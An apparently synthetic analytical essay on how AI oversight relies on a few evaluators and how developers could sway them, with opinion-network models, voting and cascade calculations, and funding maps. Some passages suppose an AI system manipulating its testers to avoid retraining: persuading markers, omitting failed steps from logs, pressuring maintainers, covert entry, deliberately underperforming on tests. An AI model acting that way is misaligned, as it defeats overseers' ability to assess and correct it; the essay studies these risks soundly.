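# Influence over the few evaluators on whom AI oversight relies

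## Why AI oversight relies on a few evaluators, and how they could be influenced

AI oversight means checking artificial intelligence systems from outside the companies that build them. Regulators, legislators, investors, journalists, academics and business customers all take part, but hardly any of them can test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) themselves. They rely on a small number of specialists who can. A gatekeeper evaluator is a person or organisation whose judgment of an AI system many others adopt without checking. Deference means adopting another's judgment instead of forming one's own from the evidence.

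Deferring to experts is usually sensible, as when patients rely on pathologists they will never meet. But it means that a party wishing to change what ministers, markets and newspaper readers believe about an AI system could do so by influencing only the few evaluators those people trust. An AI developer has an obvious commercial motive to do this. More speculatively, an AI system might have a motive too, if it had come to pursue goals of its own and a bad report would lead its makers to retrain or withdraw it.

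### The evaluators and their readers

Benchmark maintainers are probably the most visible group. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Maintainers write the tasks, run the models, publish the scores and retire outdated benchmarks. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe how the scores are used. Developers adjust their training in response to them, customers use them to choose a product, and investors and foundations use them to direct money. Regulators, who cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, read the scores alongside incident reports and the news.

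Red-teamers attack a system to find out how it fails. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, described two ways to do this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. An expert may take the model through the known steps of a particular crime to see how much it helps, or may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far the model gets. The developer is usually the first to see the results and can then repair the safeguards. Red-teaming takes a lot of expert time, so testers usually try each scenario only once, and everyone who later uses the result depends on that one attempt.

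An audit compares a company's systems and conduct with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it to also include checking whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and requires that auditors have deep access to non-public information. Regulators are the natural readers of audit reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. It also reports that other US states are setting up schemes for independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set criteria.

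Government institutes such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, primarily to inform their own governments. Others also use the results. AISI, for example, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns such findings into advice for businesses. Some nonprofits do similar work. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and publishes its measurements for governments, companies and the public.

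Specialist journalists usually don't test models themselves, but they influence the final judgment by choosing which results most people hear about and how to describe them. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a commentary on the politics of model testing, observes that frightening results do well in the media almost regardless of how often the model produced them. A behaviour that appears in 1% of trials makes nearly as good a headline as one that appears in half.

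### Why others defer to them

AI oversight relies on a few evaluators partly because the work requires expertise. People testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon need to know enough biology to write the questions and recognise a dangerous answer. The most informative tests are also the slowest. Some studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, but AISI considers them too laborious to run in every field of concern.

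Computing costs also keep others out. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The main exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. A tester with a tenth of that budget would have measured weaker performance.

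Access is the hardest thing for outside evaluators to obtain. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave AISI and CAISI a version of the model with reduced refusals. It also switched off the biological content filters for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which had from 2 to 9 April to do its work. An outsider who put the same questions to the public product would largely have measured the filters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who receives access and in what form. Most outside evaluators have had no access to the live internal systems in which developers run their models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the companies largely control which tests happen, who runs them, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

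### From a test report to a regulator's decision

AISI's work on hacking in the spring of 2026 shows how widely one evaluator's judgment can spread. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that, once given access, the model could on its own attack at least a small, weakly defended company network. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-defended target.

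AISI reached a similar judgment on GPT-5.5, which finished a 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. OpenAI included that judgment in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. OpenAI wrote that the result might indicate that the model can attack small networks with weak security, and it kept AISI's caveat about the missing defences.

Press coverage was less uniform. The trade publication Computing headlined its report on Mythos *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, while The Decoder reported that the tests could not settle whether the model would get into a well-defended system. In City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also repeated AISI's view that this was the most capable model AISI had evaluated for cyber attacks. Finance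 chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury were due to meet about the threat the following week.

On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, the financial conduct regulator, issued a joint statement to banks, insurers and other firms. They said that the capabilities of current models exceeded those of a skilled practitioner. They named no evaluator and included none of AISI's caveats. They urged firms to find and repair software flaws faster, though they said they did not intend to set new expectations. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) shows that the committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, endorsed the joint statement and saw a significant increase in risk.

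Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, then wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. Bailey (2026) described GPT-5.5 as a step change in cyber capability, citing AISI's evaluation in a footnote, and restored the warning that success in a simulation does not prove success against a defended target. He added that the Bank would probably give more weight in its cyber stress tests to attacks that hit many firms at once, and that it was considering whether firms need better ways to rebuild their systems after an attack.

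The Bank did not rely only on AISI. Bailey also mentions talks with regulated firms, AI companies and the National Cyber Security Centre, and the joint statement doesn't show how much of it rests on AISI's tests. But he cites AISI on what GPT-5.5 could do, and mentions no test by the Bank itself. There is no sign that anyone skewed AISI's findings. A skewed finding could have been passed on in the same way, though, and the caveats dropped out and came back without anyone needing to interfere.

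### Routes of influence

The table sets out seven ways of tilting an evaluator's judgment. The examples illustrate how each would work and do not describe particular incidents.

| Route | Example | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A developer commissions and pays for the assessment of its own model | Developer |
| Control of access | A developer lets a friendly tester in early and gives a critical one three days | Developer |
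| Choice of evaluator | A developer sounds out several firms and hires the most lenient | Developer |
| Selective information | A developer leaves an awkward test out of the system card, or a model leaves a failed step out of the log a tester reads | Both |
| Persuasion | Company staff, or the model itself, convince a tester that an alarming result was a fault in the set-up | Both |
| Pressure | A company threatens to sue a researcher, or an AI agent buries a volunteer maintainer in complaints | Both |
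| Covert entry | A contributor with a false identity, human or AI, gains the right to approve changes to a benchmark | Both |

Developers can influence evaluators through payment, access and the choice of evaluator because they control the contracts and computers involved. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside testing typically happens when a company opts in to it or commissions it, and that the company sets the terms in either case. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who hopes for another contract may soften the wording of a report without being aware of it. If that becomes a habit, the result is capture, a lasting bias towards the interests of the party under evaluation. A developer can also get a misleading result from honest evaluators by obtaining several assessments and using only the most favourable, a practice known as ratings shopping.

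There is also some evidence that evaluators face pressure. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

Developers may also benefit from alarming findings. Leicht argues that a finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking or scheming also advertises how capable it is, and that developers can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. Leicht offers this as political analysis and does not measure the effect, but the incentive is plausible. An evaluator can therefore favour a developer by exaggerating a model's dangerous capabilities as well as by playing them down.

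An AI system has no contracts to offer. An agent with a bank account could perhaps pay somebody, but it could not decide who receives access to itself unless its developer let it make that decision. It might instead influence evaluators through its writing, which they spend their days reading. In 2024 AISI was already using language models as automated markers, which graded answers against expert-written guides after being calibrated against human scores. Persuasive writing might therefore sway a human tester, an automated one, or both. Pressure and covert entry would be harder, since the system would have to act online over a long period, probably under a consistent false identity.

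### Influence on the evaluator and cheating on the test

A developer can cheat on an evaluation by training its model on leaked benchmark questions, and a model can cheat by recognising a test for dangerous skills and deliberately doing badly. The published result is then wrong, but the evaluator is still impartial because it marked this model the same way it marks every other. An influenced evaluator, unlike an impartial one, finds reasons not to correct the score when the cheating is discovered.

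Scores can become misleading even when nobody sets out to cheat. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which the evaluator scores every developer by the same rule, while the developers gradually learn which investments raise their scores. A gap developed between the scores and how well the models served their users. When the evaluator kept its questions and their weighting secret, the gap shrank on most benchmarks and grew on a few. The simulation is stylised, and its designers offer it as a source of hypotheses. Such secrecy is a remedy for gaming, but it would not reduce a developer's influence over a maintainer whose salary depends on that developer's goodwill.

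Giving an evaluator selective information can be cheating or influence. A doctored log that spoils one result looks like cheating. It becomes influence if it changes what the evaluator believes about the system in general, and therefore which tests the evaluator chooses to run next.

### Four conditions, and the case against worrying

Influence over evaluators threatens AI oversight only if four conditions all hold: only a few evaluators supply the judgments, others adopt those judgments without checking them, someone is able to influence these evaluators, and nobody notices that their judgments have changed.

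The GPT-5.5 case only partly meets the first two. AISI was one of three outside groups that tested the model's hacking ability, along with CAISI and the security company Irregular, and OpenAI summarised all three groups' findings in the system card. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate of any model so far when allowed five tries at each. CAISI's specialists tested the model by hand and saw only a marginal gain over an earlier OpenAI model, while Irregular judged that it would considerably help a novice or moderately skilled attacker. These findings need not conflict, since the three groups used different tests. But Bailey's footnote cites only AISI, even though the other two groups' findings were also available.

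Experiments and case histories are needed to show whether anyone can influence an evaluator, but the uncertainty in the results leaves room for influence to go unnoticed. AISI put GPT-5.5's success rate on those expert-level tasks at 90.5%, give or take 12.9 points, against 71.4%, give or take 19.8, for the previous model. Because those ranges overlap, an honest evaluator could describe the difference as a clear advance or as a suggestive one, and a reader would have trouble telling whether the choice of words was biased.

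The counterargument is that evaluators have little to offer except their credibility. An evaluator caught slanting a report could lose its readers, donors and best staff. Evaluators act as if they know this. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a published conflict-of-interest policy and discloses that companies give it large amounts of free model use.

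Concentration may also improve judgments. If ten poorly funded groups had tested Mythos Preview on a tenth of AISI's token budget, they might well have agreed and all underestimated the model. Averaging their verdicts would not have corrected this shared error. On this view, a few well-equipped institutes are better than many weak ones, and it is rational to defer to them.

Both arguments have force, but both are limited. Evaluators' reputations suffer only for faults that somebody can later detect, and readers defer to an evaluation precisely because they cannot check it. An evaluator that depends on a company for access also has to protect its reputation with that company. The argument from accuracy assumes that nobody is trying to influence the expert. Even AISI, one of the best-equipped evaluators, thought in 2024 that the science was too young to certify any system as safe, and saw great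 value in having more parties approach the problem from different angles. A single excellent evaluator may make the fewest mistakes in ordinary times and still be the easiest target for someone who wants to change many minds. The more other people's opinions derive from that evaluator's, the easier a target it becomes.

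## Formal models of how far one evaluator can move a network

Economists, statisticians and philosophers have modelled how opinions spread through groups. They mostly studied doctors, investors or abstract groups, but the same mathematics applies to a deference network, meaning the pattern of who relies on whose judgment. The models roughly show how far changing one member's mind moves the group's final opinion, and what makes that shift large or small.

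### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest of these models in 1974. Each member of a group starts with a numerical opinion, such as the probability that an AI system is safe to release. In every round, each member replaces that number with a weighted average of the group's numbers from the round before. The weights stay fixed and form the trust matrix T, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight that member i puts on member j's opinion. Each row sums to one because each member has a fixed amount of trust to divide. If p is the list of starting opinions, the opinions are Tp after one round and T(Tp) after two.

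The members eventually agree on a single number, provided that a chain of trust leads from every member to every other and that opinions do not oscillate for ever. This number is a weighted average of the starting opinions. A member's influence weight is the share of the final opinion that traces back to that member's starting opinion. The list of influence weights, s, sums to one and solves the equation sT = s. For a single member i, this means:

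s_i = s_1 T_1i + s_2 T_2i + … + s_n T_ni

A member's influence is the sum of each listener's own influence multiplied by the trust that listener places in the member. A few influential listeners can therefore give a member more influence than many listeners who have little influence themselves.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, assume that the members of such a group start with independent estimates, each correct on average but with some error. They prove that as the group grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence weight of its most influential member shrinks to zero. In that case, the members' errors cancel out. If one member keeps a fifth of the influence however large the group becomes, a fifth of that member's error remains in the consensus.

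### Four evaluators and 96 followers

Suppose that four evaluators and 96 followers form a group of 100. Each follower puts a total weight of 0.5 on the evaluators and 0.5 on the followers. Each evaluator puts 0.95 on the evaluators and only 0.05 on the followers. If E is the evaluators' combined influence, the followers have 1 − E, and the equation for s becomes:

E = 0.95E + 0.5(1 − E)

The solution is E = 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the four are equally trusted, each has an influence weight of about 0.23.

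Suppose that a developer persuades one evaluator to raise their starting estimate of the probability that a system is safe from 0.3 to 0.7. The followers' average estimate rises by 0.05 after one round, 0.07 after two and 0.08 after three, and the consensus settles 0.09 higher. In a group of 100 equals, the same change to one member would move the consensus by 0.004. Persuading all 96 followers to raise their starting estimates by 0.4 would move the consensus by 0.036, which is less than the effect of persuading the one evaluator.

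Adding more followers does not dilute the evaluators' influence. With 9,996 followers and the same division of trust, the four evaluators would still have 91% of it. Their share would also be 91% if the followers put only 0.1 of their trust in the evaluators and the evaluators put 0.01 of theirs in the followers. Golub and Jackson make the same point with a network in which everyone listens to one central member, whose influence depends on how much trust it receives compared with how much it gives back. If the evaluators in the original example put 0.5 of their trust in the followers, their share would fall to half, and the developer's effort would move the consensus by 0.05.

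The number of people who read an evaluator directly can also be a misleading guide to its influence. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the members stand in a line, and each puts a weight of 0.9 on the opinion of the person in front and 0.1 on that of the person behind. The first member, with nobody in front, puts the 0.9 on their own opinion. If the line is long, the first member has 89% of the influence, although only one other person listens to them directly. An obscure laboratory whose results reach a minister through an institute, a system card and a newspaper could be in a similar position.

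Two later papers suggest that ordinary habits make concentration worse. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* finds that a group becomes less accurate when its members give extra weight to sources that are already popular, and more accurate when they give those sources less weight. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) allows for members who start with no opinion, as most people would on the question of whether an AI system can attack a network. The group's final opinion may then reflect only a fraction of the information its members had. If all 96 followers in the example started with no opinion, the evaluators would have all the influence.

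The figure of 0.09 assumes that the captured evaluator changes their mind once and then listens to colleagues as before. But a captured evaluator stays biased. One who repeated the same estimate every round, regardless of the others' views, would eventually have an influence weight of one and pull the whole group the full 0.4. If the other evaluators trusted all four equally, they would move more than half of that distance in four rounds and about nine-tenths of it in ten.

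DeGroot's model is also too pessimistic because its members receive evidence only at the start. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Jadbabaie, Sandroni and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2010), members keep observing the world while they exchange opinions. Under mild assumptions, the group then learns the truth, even if its most persuasive members are its least informed. This is reassuring about faults that customers meet every day, such as a coding assistant that works less well than they would expect from its scores, but less so about rare and dangerous capabilities, because a regulator may see no evidence of its own until somebody has used them.

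### Panels that vote

A regulator often needs a yes or a no instead of an average. Suppose that five evaluators each decide independently whether a system is safe, that each is right 80% of the time, and that the majority decides. The majority will be right 94.2% of the time. If a developer captures one evaluator, who then always votes wrong, the majority will be right only if at least three of the other four are, which happens 81.9% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for panels of other sizes.

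| Evaluators on the panel | Majority right, none captured | One captured | Two captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0% | n/a |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% |

A panel of three with one captured member does worse than a single honest evaluator. A panel with one captured member needs nine members in total to match a panel of five honest evaluators.

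These results hold only if the evaluators judge independently. If all five follow one evaluator, the panel is right 80% of the time, and whoever captures that evaluator decides every vote. The same is true if only two of the five adopt a third's verdict, because those three outvote the other two. Shared errors do similar damage without any deference. If the developer gives all five a version of the model whose filters hide a dangerous skill, they may all miss it.

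### Verdicts given one after another

Evaluators rarely vote at the same time. One usually publishes first, and the others read that report before writing their own. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people in this position can end up ignoring their own information.

Suppose again that each evaluator's private evidence is right 80% of the time, that both answers are equally likely at the start, and that later evaluators see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The first evaluator follows their own evidence. The second does the same if their evidence agrees with the first verdict, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two verdicts agree, they outweigh any single piece of evidence, so the third evaluator should give the same verdict regardless of their own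 evidence. The fourth evaluator therefore learns nothing from the third verdict and goes along as well. This is an information cascade, in which later verdicts look like confirmation but add no information.

With these numbers, the group settles on the right answer 86% of the time, however many evaluators take part. Five evaluators who voted without seeing each other's verdicts would do better. If a developer captures the first evaluator and nobody suspects it, the figure falls to 34%. Capturing the tenth would almost never change the outcome, because a cascade has nearly always started by then. A developer that decides who gets access first therefore has some power over the outcome, even if it cannot influence most of the evaluators.

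People who reason less carefully are even more exposed to influence. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) concerns people who overlook that earlier speakers were themselves copying others. Early speakers then have undue influence on the eventual consensus, and the group can go wrong in more ways.

Cascades are fragile, however, because they rest on little evidence, and a small amount of new public information can be enough to overturn one. Bikhchandani and his co-authors used them to explain sudden reversals of fashion as well as conformity. The model also depends on evaluators seeing only each other's verdicts. If the first evaluator published full logs with its verdict, later evaluators could combine that evidence with their own. An evaluator with much stronger evidence than the others would also have good reason to depart from their verdict.

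### Misleading people without bribing anyone

In each calculation so far, somebody has changed an evaluator's judgment. Philosophers of science have studied how a company can mislead a research community, or the officials who read the community's work, while every independent researcher stays honest.

Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, began with a company that openly takes part in the research. In their simulation, doctors prescribe whichever of two drugs they think is better, record the results and share them with their neighbours in a network. The company tests only its own drug, which is slightly worse, and its results are always somewhat too favourable. The doctors can never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they all prescribe it, the company is the only source of data on the other one, and its results eventually lead a doctor to switch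 back. That doctor's honest results then show that the company's drug is worse, and the cycle repeats.

More contact among doctors helped. Six doctors who all shared results with one another used the better drug 63% of the time, against 42% in a sparser network. Letting doctors reduce their trust in sources whose results looked implausible helped more. In one comparison, it raised use of the better drug from almost never to 80%. A large bias was easier to detect than a small one, so the company did best by exaggerating only slightly. Some doctors never learned to discount the company's results, because those results had already shaped their idea of what was plausible. A developer has a similar advantage when only it can test some property of its own model.

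A later paper, *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), removed the biased results altogether. It drew on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed, published prolifically and rose in the profession. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Estimates of the number of people they killed run to tens or even hundreds of thousands.

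Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection, and they simulated it with 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug had a success rate of 45%, against 50% for no treatment, but the researchers used different methods, and some of these happened to make the drug look better than it was. The company gave extra money to researchers who used those methods. These researchers then ran more trials, which swayed their colleagues, and trained more of the newcomers, who inherited their methods. Although the researchers changed their beliefs only in response to data, the community was less likely to reach the truth the more the company spent.

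Funding from an independent public agency made matters worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. Accuracy improved considerably when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging applicants.

Industrial selection depends on variety in methods, and it did not occur where everyone used the same one. This complicates the case for diversity as a defence, because a wider range of evaluators also gives a developer more choice of whom to support. AI testing offers plenty of choice, partly because testers with small computing budgets tend to report that models are less capable. A developer that wanted reassuring results could give early access and free computing to groups that favour short tests, even if every group reported its results honestly.

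A company can also influence what officials read without interfering in the research itself. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled a strategy of the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet highlighting favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In their simulation, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers run no experiments. They start sceptical of the new treatment and update their beliefs using results from the scientists they consult. A propagandist also sends them every result, from any of the scientists, that happens to favour the old treatment.

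Honest research produces plenty of misleading results for the propagandist to send. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, 26% of studies will show it succeeding in fewer than half of their patients. With 20 scientists, that is about five misleading studies a round. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to send.

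Policy makers did better when they consulted more scientists and when the studies were larger. Adding scientists they did not consult often made things worse, because it gave the propagandist more stray results to choose from. A propagandist who paid for new studies and published only the favourable ones could also succeed, especially by running many tiny studies. But promoting other people's work was often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to discredit. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled an honest journalist who always reported one result from each side. This never made the policy makers' beliefs more accurate than reporting results at random, and often made them less accurate.

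Red-teaming often resembles the small studies in this model, since testers usually try each scenario only once. Mythos Preview's success rate on the simulated network attack was 3 in 10. At that rate, seven in ten testers who tried once would see it fail, and a developer could truthfully publicise only their results.

The policy makers in the model take what the propagandist sends at face value. Policy makers who knew that somebody had selected the results could discount them, though they would need some idea of how many results they had not seen. The effect is also partly due to double counting, because policy makers sometimes receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead.

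### The best of several honest scores

Ratings shopping applies the same principle to evaluations that the developer commissions. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models sellers of financial assets who can obtain several credit ratings and disclose only the most favourable. The published ratings are then too high even though every agency's estimate is unbiased. Shopping gains the seller little when assets are simple, because the agencies largely agree, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make it worthwhile. In the model, more competition among agencies makes the problem worse, a prediction that researchers have since tested in the field.

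If the scores' errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. AISI's success rate for the model before GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks had a margin of error of plus or minus 19.8 percentage points. If that is a conventional 95% range, the standard deviation is about 10 points. A developer that commissioned five such tests and published only the best result could therefore expect to gain about 12 points, more than half of the difference AISI measured between that model and GPT-5.5. The same calculation applies to a developer that enters several private versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score.

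A reader who knew that the developer had commissioned five tests could subtract the expected gain from shopping. Shopping therefore works only if readers do not know how many tests there were. Requiring developers to register every evaluation before it starts would remove most of the advantage without changing the evaluators. Developers also gain less from shopping if the evaluators make the same errors, because their scores rise and fall together.

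### When deferring is still the better choice

Golub and Jackson warn about opinion leaders, but they allow that heavy attention to a few people does no harm if their information is much better than everyone else's. In the example of four evaluators and 96 followers, if everyone's errors are independent, relying mainly on the evaluators beats giving all 100 members equal weight only if the evaluators' errors are less than about a fifth as large as the followers'. Evaluators of frontier AI could well meet that standard, since someone who has spent weeks testing a model with its filters off knows far more about it than someone who has read about it. Many of the followers' errors also come from the same headlines and marketing, so averaging them helps less than the calculation assumes.

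A single evaluator who is right 95% of the time is slightly better than the panel of five who are each right 80% of the time, but a small risk that a developer captures an evaluator can reverse this. Capture ruins the single evaluator's verdict, while capture of one panel member lowers the panel's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. If the chance of capturing one evaluator is the same under either arrangement, the panel becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 1%. The threshold rises to about 5.5% if the single evaluator is right 99% of the time.

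## Mapping studies of who evaluates frontier AI and who pays

The formal models show what follows from a known pattern of trust. In practice, researchers have to infer that pattern from what developers, evaluators and donors publish. Several have mapped who tests frontier models, who pays the testers and who knows whom, which are all easier to observe than who relies on whose judgment.

### Who does the testing

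*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outside groups did the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card, and the same groups appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards.

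A group that tests several developers' models can compare them on equal terms, and it may depend less on any one developer's goodwill. But a fault in its methods would affect several system cards, and readers might mistake those cards for independent evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* names outside groups including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, AISI and CAISI. Most specialise; Apollo Research, for instance, looks for deception and scheming. Only the two government institutes, AISI and CAISI, work across several fields. A reader with a question about one risk may therefore have only two or three outside opinions to consult.

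However, system cards give only a partial view because developers decide which evaluations to feature, as Leicht points out. A tester whose results a developer disliked might not appear at all. Studies that searched more widely found far more outside work. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined how 186 developer reports and 248 third-party sources covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

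Outside evaluation is fairly common, but little of it is done with the developer's cooperation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The number of capable evaluators may also shrink as models improve. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that a test question distinguishes between the best models only if some pass and others fail, so its difficulty must be close to the limit of what they can do. Benchmark makers must therefore keep writing harder questions, which fewer people are qualified to write. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the cost of a useful new question rises at an increasing rate as models improve. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1,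 a platform for expert workers that benefits if customers believe this, but the argument about difficulty doesn't depend on micro1's data.

### Who pays the testers

The ICML study found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders funded the outside evaluations. Some of the money came from developers whose models the recipients help to evaluate. Funding was also significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

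A comparison with chance is useful because some funders would make more grants than others even if grants were assigned to funders at random. But even modest concentration can fail such a test. Suppose ten funders make 500 grants between them and each grant is equally likely to come from any of the ten, so the expected number is 50 each. If one funder made 80 grants and the others shared the rest about evenly, a standard chi-squared test would reject chance at the 5% level, although the largest funder would have only 16% of the total. Real funders also have specialities, so nobody would expect their grants to look random. For the risk of capture, the size of the largest funders' shares matters more than whether chance could explain them.

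Some evaluators publish details of their income. Epoch AI, a research group, lists clients on its *Support us* page, including a developer (Google DeepMind), a regulator (the EU AI Office) and an investment firm (Bridgewater Associates). It discloses more than many organisations would, but it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

Philanthropists also pay for tests that regulators use. In 2026 the charity Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month project testing whether AI models manipulate people. The EU AI Office wanted the results before its new enforcement powers took effect in August. Founders Pledge does not sell AI models, but its choice of projects affects which risks the regulator can test for.

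The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The bulletin's description covers the whole field, so it doesn't establish how much of any evaluator's budget Coefficient Giving provides.

A shared funder could influence evaluators without instructing them, as the company did in Holman and Bruner's simulations of industrial selection. A philanthropist worried about catastrophes could influence them in the same way, though probably toward alarm. An evaluator's exposure depends on how much of its budget one donor supplies and whether anyone else would replace the money, and we can't learn either from just counting funders.

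The ICML researchers acknowledge that their map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. In his reading, the standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If he is right, an evaluator could meet the standard and still have close ties to a developer that a map based on disclosures would not include.

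### Shared networks and schools of thought

Evaluators and developers often share professional and social networks, which may also lead them to think alike. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva make this argument in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues quote their description of "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. The two groups often have "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI, and Bogen and her co-authors fear an ideological monoculture that would weaken scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and the evaluators those companies contract.

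Bak-Coleman is harsher, arguing that the Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and a revolving door of staff.

There is a similar overlap among the people who write about evaluators. Stephen Casper is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and the Belfer Center study. Anka Reuel is a co-author of the first two and the lead author of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI also helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes standards for work like their own. None of this suggests bad faith. These publications criticise developers freely, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that its contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim. But any agreement among the four publications would reflect fewer independent views than their long author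 lists suggest.

It is hard to tell how much social overlap matters. Evaluators with the same training could all overlook the same problem, and an argument that persuaded one might persuade the rest. But they might equally agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Kalkar and colleagues think that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Researchers could test the effect of social ties by giving the same model to evaluators with close ties to its developer and to others with none, and comparing their verdicts.

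### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart of task-completion time horizons is a good example of a widely used judgment. It plots how long a task AI models can complete, by the date of each model's release. METR sets the models a large collection of tasks, originally in software, and rates the difficulty of each one by the time a human expert needs for it. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form:

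P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A horizon of five hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, not that it can work for five hours.

Forecasters use the chart to estimate when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, against a historical average of 210, and concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons are growing tenfold a year and treats this as a sign that AGI may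 be only about three years away. These predictions are weaker evidence of reliance than a regulator's or company's decision would be.

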